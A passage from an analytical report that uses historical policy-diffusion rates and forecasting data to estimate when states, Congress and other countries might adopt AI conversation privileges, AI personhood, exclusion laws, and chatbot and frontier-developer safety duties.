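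Eight of the nine proposals in that group succeeded (89 percent), compared with 10 of the other 17 (59 percent), but luck could explain the difference. If the 18 successes had fallen at random among the 26 proposals, at least eight would have landed in that group about 13 percent of the time.

Opposition from public officials is harder to test, because only the telegraph privilege and the reporter's privilege threatened to take evidence from prosecutors and investigators. The telegraph privilege failed, and the reporter's privilege took 78 years to reach half the states. The clearest comparison is between the states and Congress. Forty-three state legislatures accepted the reporter's privilege, but Congress has refused it for 97 years, and federal prosecutors need reporters' testimony to trace leaks.

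The Uniform Law Commission's draft act requiring police to record interrogations in full is not in the table, but it supports the same reading. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, backs the act. In Pennsylvania, the police union and some district attorneys oppose it, and Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* calls enactment there unlikely in the near term. This matters for AI conversations because prosecutors already use them as evidence.

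Trade pressure mostly affected where an idea spread after its first recognition. The United States offered to protect chip designs from countries with similar laws, which led Japan and the European Community to pass their own within about two years. American pressure also helped persuade Japan to protect software by copyright instead of creating a special right for it. Europe made the same kind of offer with its database right, but Congress did not create a matching one, perhaps because American publishers could qualify for the European right through a subsidiary.

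### How the proposal is written

Lawmakers might prefer a proposal that fits a category they already have, and research supports this. The sociologist Everett Rogers named five traits that affect how quickly people take up something new: relative advantage, compatibility, complexity, trialability and observability (Center for the Study of Federalism, *Policy Diffusion*). In *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations*, Makse and Volden (2011) applied these traits to 27 criminal justice policies that states considered between 1973 and 2002. They found that a policy's advantage over what it replaced, its complexity and its compatibility with past practice all affected the chance of adoption.

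The 28 cases give weak support to the idea that stretching an old category helps a proposal succeed. All four outcomes coded as extensions are successes, but only because a failed request for an extension is coded as a refusal. Grouping proposals by what supporters first requested is a fairer test. Seven settled proposals began as requests to stretch an old category, and four succeeded in that form: software copyright, electronic contracts, companies run by software, and product liability for software. The telegraph privilege failed despite Cooley's close analogy to sealed letters, and so did the claim that an AI can be an inventor. Chip makers asked for copyright and got a new right instead.

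New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced on October 5, 2026, would classify chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care. Its sponsors adapted a model bill by three advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). The bill thus has a familiar category and a finished text, and it would also limit what companies may do with chat logs. It was still in committee in mid-November, and its outcome will add to the evidence.

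Having a uniform act already drafted seems to help a proposal win adoption in one state, but not in half of them. Each of the two uniform acts in the table gained its first state within a year. One eventually reached 49 states, while the other stopped at two. The Uniform Law Commission's *Acts Overview* counts more than 300 uniform and model acts but names only some of the most widely adopted, such as the Uniform Commercial Code and the Anatomical Gift Act, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

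Narrowing a proposal has often helped it pass. Florida's reporters and the sponsor of California's frontier bill both won a milder law after a governor vetoed a stronger one. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Illinois's 2026 act covers only models that bring in more than $500 million a year and take massive computing power to train, which leaves most companies with no reason to object. Narrowing was not enough for the 2004 database bill that libraries welcomed, the 2013 federal shield bill with its exception for harmful leaks, or Connecticut's reduced bill on algorithmic discrimination.

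Opponents can also narrow a proposal. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes technology companies that help draft state rules while trying to exempt some of their main products. A sponsor who agrees faces less opposition but gets a weaker law, which the table would still record as a success.

In every adopted proposal, a human or a company holds the right or bears the duty. The two proposals that would have given a legal role to the AI itself, as a person or as an inventor, both failed. With only two cases, the small-sample formula still estimates an adoption rate of 25 percent, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Ships and rivers have gained legal personhood, but humans answer for them in court. Six proposals that gave the right or duty to a human or a company also failed.

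### Victims and speed

Six of the adopted ideas had victims whom legislators or judges could name or count, including jailed reporters, Abigail Roberson, an injured power-tool user, bettors at the Miami dog track, 265,000 California state employees, and teenagers who killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. The parents featured in McQue's report include Cynthia Montoya of Thornton, Colorado, whose daughter Juliana started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Colorado passed its chatbot law this year.

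Victims seem to matter more for an idea's spread than for its first recognition. Five of the six ideas with victims reached half the states, and the sixth, chatbot duties, reached 12 states in 16 months. Only two of the other eight state-level ideas reached half the states, but four of those eight date from 2018 or later and have had little time to spread. Among ideas that began before 2018, all five with victims and two of the four without reached half the states, a difference that could easily be chance.

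Larger studies have examined the same question under the name of salience, meaning how much attention a subject gets. Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, fitted a model from marketing research to 81 state policies. In its usual form, the rate at which the remaining states adopt a policy is

a + b × F,

where F is the share of eventual adopters that have already acted. The constant a measures pressure from outside, such as a federal mandate, and b measures imitation.

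The average b was about 1.0 across all 81 policies, 1.3 for eight child welfare policies, and only 0.27 for five rules on professional licenses. At those values, once half the eventual adopters have acted, each remaining one has about a 49 percent chance of adopting a child welfare policy in the next year, but only about a 13 percent chance of adopting a licensing rule. The Amber Alert, a system for publicizing child abductions, had a b of 3. Boushey expected child welfare policies to spread faster because they are simple, popular and prominent, while licensing rules anger the affected profession and interest few other people.

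Chatbot duties have spread the way child welfare policies do, and nearly all of them include protections for minors. Boushey's groups are small, though, and the differences among them were not statistically significant by the usual standard. He also included only policies that at least ten states had adopted, so he would have missed failures on popular subjects.

Researchers have not established how salience and complexity interact. Sean Nicholson-Crotty argued in 2009, based on 57 policies, that salience speeds adoption, complexity slows it, and salience helps less when a policy is complex. Legislators can copy a simple rule at once but need experts to assess a complicated one. Mallinson (2016), in *Building a Better Speed Trap*, tested these claims on 172 policies with two measures of salience. More coverage in the *New York Times* was associated with faster adoption. Greater public concern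 in Gallup polls was associated with slower adoption of simple policies and had no clear effect on complex ones. Federal money cut the time to adoption by roughly 40 percent.

In *Policy Diffusion Speed*, Menon and Mallinson returned to the question with the much larger SPID database. They again found that complexity reduces the effect of salience, but the results differed substantially among the older collections that make up the database, so the effect may depend on which laws a scholar collected.

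The measure of complexity is also crude. Researchers classify a policy as complex if it falls in a field such as energy, health care or taxation, regardless of what the text requires. The two uniform acts of 1999 both dealt with contracts involving computers and would probably get the same rating, but one could fit in a few sentences and the other was a long set of rules.

Measures of speed can also mislead when they ignore states that never adopt a law. Mallinson's example is bottle deposit laws. An older measure counted them as spreading fast because 10 of the 11 states that adopted one did so within 15 years, though the other 39 never did. By that measure, the software contract law would be among the fastest in American history, because both its adoptions came in one year.

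Rapid adoption is not evidence that a law works. Shipan and Volden (2021), in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*, argue that good policies win out only when states can observe one another's experiments, have time to learn from them, and have officials with the expertise and incentives to do so. Otherwise states imitate, compete or give in to coercion, and bad policies can spread as easily as good ones. Ten states passed chatbot laws in 2026, when the oldest such law was barely a year old, and three of them used nearly identical penalties. The European database right survived although the Commission could not show that it had increased database production. A forecaster should therefore give little weight to whether a proposal is wise.

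### What 28 cases can support

These cases are few, and most are ones that lawyers and historians remember. The person classifying them also knows how each one ended, which makes it easy to call breach notification narrow and data ownership broad. The only safeguard would be to have someone who doesn't know the outcomes classify the original texts, and that has not been done here.

With eight predictors, some may look good by chance. If each had a 13 percent chance of doing as well as having an organized backer did, and they were independent, at least one would do so about two times in three. It is also easy to invent rules that nobody would have proposed before seeing the list. One such rule is that proposals to create ownership of information fail. Half of the eight failures would have created it, but chip makers and European database publishers won similar rights. Party control is a strong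 predictor in the larger studies of state laws, but it is of no use here because so many of the cases are federal, European or judge-made.

Several codes are debatable, and they greatly affect the success rate. The next table shows the rate as each one is switched in turn to the strict choice, with earlier changes kept.

| Change | Recognized | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled cases as coded | 18 | 26 | 69% |
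| Colorado's duty of care, cut back before it applied, counts as refused | 17 | 26 | 65% |
| The software contract law, stuck at two states, counts as refused | 16 | 26 | 62% |
| Genetic data counts as part of the failed idea of data ownership | 15 | 25 | 60% |
| The federal shield bills count as a separate refusal | 15 | 26 | 58% |
| The two open proposals count as refused | 15 | 28 | 54% |
| Extensions count as refusals to create a category | 11 | 28 | 39% |
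| Eight forgotten failures join the list | 11 | 36 | 31% |

A generous coder could instead count Brazil's former special law for software as recognition and treat ownership of personal data as still open, since any senator can reintroduce the bill. Also counting the exclusion laws and the library statutes as separate successes would give 21 of 27, or 78 percent.

The biggest single drop comes from treating extensions as refusals. The number of forgotten failures in the last row is a guess.

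Counting bills instead of ideas would lower the adoption rate further. The Future of Privacy Forum lists nine chatbot bills from 2026 that passed at least one chamber and then died. Five of them came from California, Hawaii, Maine, Utah and Washington, which all have at least a narrow chatbot law anyway.

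## Estimates for AI rights, duties and statuses

The probabilities in the table are this reference's own estimates, made in early December 2026. Each is a historical rate adjusted up or down by judgment.

| Event | Own estimate, by end of 2030 | Own estimate, by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one state makes some AI conversations privileged | 25% | 45% |
| Federal law makes some AI conversations privileged | 8% | 20% |
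| Any country recognizes an AI system as a legal person | 6% | 20% |
| At least one more state enacts an exclusion law | 93% | 98% |
| Ten or more states have exclusion laws | 15% | 65% |
| Half the states have safety duties for companion chatbots | 60% | 85% |
| Half the states have duties for frontier developers | 2% | 12% |

To count, a state privilege must come from a statute in force or a ruling by the state's highest court, and it must cover a person's own conversations with an AI. Work product protection doesn't count, since trial judges already apply it to chatbots. A federal privilege can come from Congress, the Supreme Court or a federal appeals court. For personhood, a statute or binding ruling must let an AI system hold a right or owe a duty in its own name, so a company run by software for human owners doesn't qualify.

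### Frontier developers: one calculation in full

California, New York and Illinois have enacted duties for developers of the most capable models, which leaves 47 states. DellaVigna and Kim put the yearly chance that a state adopts an ordinary law at 3 to 5 percent. At 5 percent, the chance that a state adopts within five years is

1 − 0.95^5 = 0.23,

and 47 × 0.23 is about 11 states. Over ten years the chance is 1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40, or about 19 states. At 3 percent the same steps give about 7 states in five years and 12 in ten.

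These figures are too high for a young law because they leave out laws that stalled before a fifth state adopted them. As a rough guide, of the nine ideas in the historical record that began before 2018 and spread state by state, eight reached at least five states. The small-sample formula turns that into (8 + 1) / (9 + 2), or 82 percent. People forget stalled laws more easily than successful ones, so 75 percent seems fairer. The last two columns include this 75 percent factor, assuming that a stalled law gains no more states.

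| Yearly hazard | New states in five years | New states in ten years | Five years, discounted | Ten years, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | 19 | 8 | 14 |
| 3% | 7 | 12 | 5 | 9 |

Adding the three existing states brings the total to 12 to 17 by late 2036. Only four yearly rounds of legislative sessions remain before the end of 2030, so the total by then would be 7 to 10.

For half the states to adopt within ten years, 22 more would have to do so. That would take an average hazard of about 6 percent a year, a little below the rate for strict product liability. If the states decided independently, at least 22 would adopt about one time in five at a hazard of 5 percent, and almost never at 3 percent. A disaster involving an AI model could push the rate well above 5 percent, but adoption could also stall, which would lower it.

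Party control also lowers the estimate, since Democrats govern all three states. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, shows how much party can matter. DellaVigna and Kim found that 26 states joined the original program within its first year and 37 within two, regardless of how they voted. When Congress offered to pay nearly the whole cost of expanding it under the Affordable Care Act, adoption followed party lines, even though the holdout states had a larger share of residents who stood to benefit.

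A statistical method called a cure model allows for some states never adopting. It adds one factor to the calculation above, the share of remaining states that would ever adopt. Suppose only 20 of the remaining 47 would ever accept frontier duties. At a 5 percent annual hazard, about 8 of them would adopt in ten years, and the total could never exceed 23, including the 3 that already have.

But three states are very little evidence about which others might adopt. Mallinson and Jansa found that the apparent effect of ideology, like that of neighboring states, could come and go as more states adopted a law. Ideology was statistically significant for state anti-hazing laws when 16 to 19 states had adopted, but not before or after. For living will laws, it was significant in the first two runs and then faded. They also warn that a state that a cure model treats as never adopting may still adopt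 once its politics change, citing right-to-work laws, which stalled and then started spreading again. The party pattern is therefore a reason to lower the estimate slightly, to 12 percent, but not to assume that half the states will never adopt.

### Checking the method on exclusion laws

Laws that deny AI personhood can be used as a test because Idaho passed the first one more than four years ago. From 2023 to 2026, three states adopted such a law over 191 state-years in which states did not yet have one, a hazard of 3/191, or about 0.016 per state per year.

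A forecaster who applied the 3 to 5 percent range at the end of 2022 would have expected six to nine adoptions by now, or four to seven after the discount for stalling, but there were three. The chance of three or fewer adoptions was about one in six if the true rate was 3 percent, and about one in eighty if it was 5 percent. The method therefore overestimated adoptions of these laws even with the discount, and the top of the range looks too high for a law that has no victims to point to and solves no immediate problem.

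Three adoptions are too few to estimate the rate precisely and are compatible with anything from about 0.4 to 4 percent a year. At 1.6 percent, about seven states would have exclusion laws by the end of 2030 and about eleven by the end of 2036. There are reasons to expect somewhat higher totals. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of an investigation of all the bills, reports near-verbatim texts, evidence of coordination across state lines and virtually no organized opposition. The Democratic sponsor in Kentucky may also widen the bills' appeal. But Oklahoma's bill died despite passing the House by a wide margin, and states that never gave AI systems rights have little need to hurry.

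One more adoption somewhere is close to certain, simply because 46 states will each have four chances by 2030.

### Chatbot duties

Twelve states have safety duties for companion chatbots, so 13 of the other 38 would have to adopt them to reach half the states. That would happen by 2030 if about 10 percent of the remaining states adopted them each year, or by 2036 if about 4 percent did. In 2026 the rate was 21 percent. Computer crime laws averaged 11 percent a year and breach notification laws 16 percent until half the states had them. At either rate, half the states would have chatbot safety duties by 2030.

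Other states may not follow, since the states most eager to act have probably already done so. Arizona's governor vetoed a chatbot bill that a House committee had approved unanimously. According to Sievers, a Google manager had told legislators that the company supported the bill and already had all the safeguards it required. The Future of Privacy Forum's tracker lists a Michigan bill that has passed only one chamber.

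The estimate also depends on the definition of a chatbot law. The Future of Privacy Forum uses a broader definition and counts 15 states that already have one. On that count, ten more states would be enough to reach 25, which would take a hazard of about 8 percent.

Congress is the other uncertainty. According to the tracker, the House has passed one bill that covers chatbots, the KIDS Act, and Senate committees have approved two others. If Congress adopted national rules that overrode state laws, the count of states could stop below 25 even though the duty applied everywhere. The estimate would then be wrong about the states although the idea had succeeded. About five points of the shortfall from 100 percent in 2036 account for that case.

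### A privilege for AI conversations

Only Arizona's legislature has considered this privilege, so there is no adoption rate to project. Two substitute rates give similar estimates. The five proposals for rights in software, chips and databases had a combined hazard of 6 percent a year, which yields a 22 percent chance of a first adoption by 2030 and 46 percent by 2036. If instead one state considers a privilege bill each year, and each bill has a 9 percent chance of passing, the rate for bills that could affect AI businesses, the chance is 31 percent by 2030 and 61 percent by 2036.

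The lower pair seems closer to the truth. Prosecutors already use chat logs, and they delayed or weakened the reporter's privilege for decades. The legislatures most active on AI are also moving in the opposite direction from Arizona's bill, which would have treated a chatbot like a human professional. Tennessee banned AI therapy chatbots in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum classifies seven enacted chatbot laws as restricting chatbots from providing licensed health services. Legislatures that bar chatbots from acting as therapists are unlikely to extend therapist privilege to conversations with them.

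A privilege could be narrow, which keeps the estimate from falling further. A state that protected only chats with a tool supplied by a clinic or a public defender's office would satisfy the definition. OpenAI also wants some version of a privilege, and proposals backed by an organized industry have mostly succeeded.

The best comparison for a federal privilege is the reporter's shield bill, which Congress has refused to pass for 97 years. Applying the small-sample formula to those years gives (0 + 1) / (97 + 2), or 1 percent a year, which is about 4 percent by 2030 and 10 percent by 2036. The Supreme Court is unlikely to act before the states do, given its reasoning in *Jaffee*.

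Appeals courts add about the same amount. One of them could take a small step from *Kovel* and extend attorney-client privilege to a client who needs an AI translator to speak with a lawyer. That would extend an old category, and most of the 20 percent reflects changes much narrower than a general privilege for chats.

### Personhood and what other forecasters expect

No legislature has a bill to make AI systems legal persons. The nearest precedent is legal personhood for natural objects, which took 42 years to go from proposal to national statute. One success in 42 years is a rate of 2.4 percent a year, which gives a 9 percent chance by 2030 and 22 percent by 2036. The estimates in the table are a little lower, particularly for 2030, because no organized group is seeking the status for AI systems, whereas organized groups sought it for rivers. They aren't much lower because nearly two hundred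 countries could act, and a single court might grant the status, as one in India briefly did for the Ganges.

Metaculus, a forecasting site that combines probabilities submitted by volunteers, has a similar question, *Will AI be given legal rights or be protected from abuse*, which covers any part of the United States before 2035. Around the end of 2024, 213 forecasters put the probability at 22 percent, with the middle half of them between 12 and 35. That works out at about 2.5 percent a year, close to the rate for rivers. A later forecast, shown in a list of questions beside Metaculus' *In the 2021 AIMS survey, what percentage of US adults agreed* (2022), was 15 percent. The question covers a smaller area than the one in the table but more kinds of law, since a law against tormenting a chatbot would be enough.

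Forecasters see full legal equality as much further off. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will U.S. law recognize an artificial entity as a natural person?* (2023) is 2050 and the lower quartile is 2041, based on only 26 forecasters. In law, a natural person is a human being, so this is a far higher bar than corporate status.

Play-money prediction markets give higher estimates. Mantic, a site that mirrors them, lists a 35 percent chance that some country will recognize an AI as a person deserving of some rights before 2029, and 36 percent on the question about American rights or protection from abuse, well above Metaculus. The first figure is hard to reconcile with another market's 58 percent chance that some country will recognize AI systems or robots as nonhuman persons by the end of 2055. If the 35 and 58 percent figures were both right, the yearly chance would drop to about 1.6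 percent from 2029, just as AI systems were becoming more capable. These figures deserve little weight because few people have a reason to correct play-money prices in a market that won't settle for decades.

The wording of a forecasting question can matter more than the forecast. The Metaculus question *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood, among other provisions?* had a 25 percent forecast and resolved as "yes" after the 2017 vote. The measure Parliament passed was not binding, so counting this result as a legal adoption of AI personhood would be wrong.

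Expert surveys cover the conditions for legal change more than the change itself. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 40 percent chance by 2040.

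The survey then asked what society would look like ten years after the first digital mind, assuming that it was a machine learning system and arrived by 2040. The median answers:

| Ten years after the first digital mind | Median |
|---|---|
| Chance that at least 10,000 digital minds consistently claim a right to legal protection | 80% |
| Chance that at least 10,000 consistently claim civil rights, such as legal personhood | 70% |
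| Share of citizens who favor basic protection from harm | 50% |
| Share of citizens who favor civil rights as well | 30% |
| Chance that the subject is among the five most contentious in American politics | 37.5% |

Only one respondent in ten expected a majority of citizens to favor civil rights for digital minds. About 50 of the 67 respondents answered these questions, and their answers on political attention varied widely. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. If so, the 30 percent may be too high.

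Law professors seem even more skeptical. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of more than 500 professors at leading American law schools in which just over 6 percent took the position favorable to AI systems on legal status. Their views can influence the law because judges often adopt arguments from legal scholarship, as they did with Warren and Brandeis's article on privacy.

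### Does AI fit the past cases?

All of these estimates assume that lawmakers will treat AI roughly as they treated earlier technologies. There are serious reasons to doubt it.

AI differs from earlier technologies in how fast it changes, so a legislature that meets for a few months a year may face a different technology each time it convenes. Voters' children also form close attachments to AI on a scale they never did to telegrams or databases. A 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which Sievers cites, found that about 20 percent of high school students had been in a romantic relationship with an AI or knew someone who had, and 42 percent had used AI for companionship or knew someone who had.

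Unlike rivers and ships, AI systems may ask for rights themselves. If the survey's respondents are right, thousands of articulate systems could be asking within a decade of the first digital mind, and some of their users would be fond of them. Supporters could also argue, as *AI Rights for Human Safety* does, that rights for AI systems would protect people, an argument that was not available for rivers.

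But these demands would probably come too late to change much by 2036. The median respondent thought there was a 20 percent chance of a digital mind by 2030. If its existence would raise the chance of AI personhood within six years by 20 percentage points, which is a guess, this adds four points to the chance of AI personhood by 2036. Companies may also prevent the demands, since, as some respondents pointed out, they have commercial reasons to train models not to make them. However, the public could come to believe that AI systems are conscious well before any is, and a legislature would respond to that belief.

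The opposing case is that institutions set the pace. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) argues that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that human and organizational change will determine how fast its effects arrive. The paper is about AI's effects on society, not the adoption of legal categories, but its argument carries over easily. AI can draft a bill in seconds, but drafting is not what holds bills up. Arizona's privilege bill was one sentence long and still died in a Senate committee. Committees, vetoes and the wait for a suitable lawsuit would slow a law about AI as they slow any other.

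On this view, the historical hazards already include most of what matters, and the estimates need little adjustment. A stricter version is that the rush of 2026 was a burst of attention and that AI proposals will move more slowly than the record suggests. To show how much the choice of view changes the estimates, the next table recalculates the chances for the end of 2036, halving every yearly hazard for the stricter institutional view and doubling it for the view that AI breaks the pattern.

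| Event by end of 2036 | Hazards halved | Own estimate | Hazards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state privilege for AI conversations | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| A federal privilege | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| An AI system as a legal person anywhere | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| Ten or more states with exclusion laws | 25% | 65% | 90% |
| Chatbot duties in half the states | 65% | 85% | 95% |
| Frontier duties in half the states | 1% | 12% | 40% |

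The estimate for frontier duties is the most sensitive to the speed of adoption. At ordinary rates they would fall just short of 25 states, so a modest change in speed is enough to carry them past that number or leave them far short. The estimate for chatbot duties hardly depends on the dispute over speed, because these duties are already nearly halfway to 25 states.

Over the last two years, chatbot duties have spread unusually fast, but duties for frontier AI and exclusion laws have not, and judges have handled AI conversations with decades-old doctrines. AI has so far sped up lawmaking where children were visibly hurt and parents could testify about it. Breach notification laws, which had nothing to do with AI, spread even faster in 2005, also after a visible harm.

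That favors the institutional view for privileges and frontier duties, and barely changes the estimates in the table. The personhood estimate is the one that could be much too low, because no earlier technology has been able to ask a court or legislature for anything.
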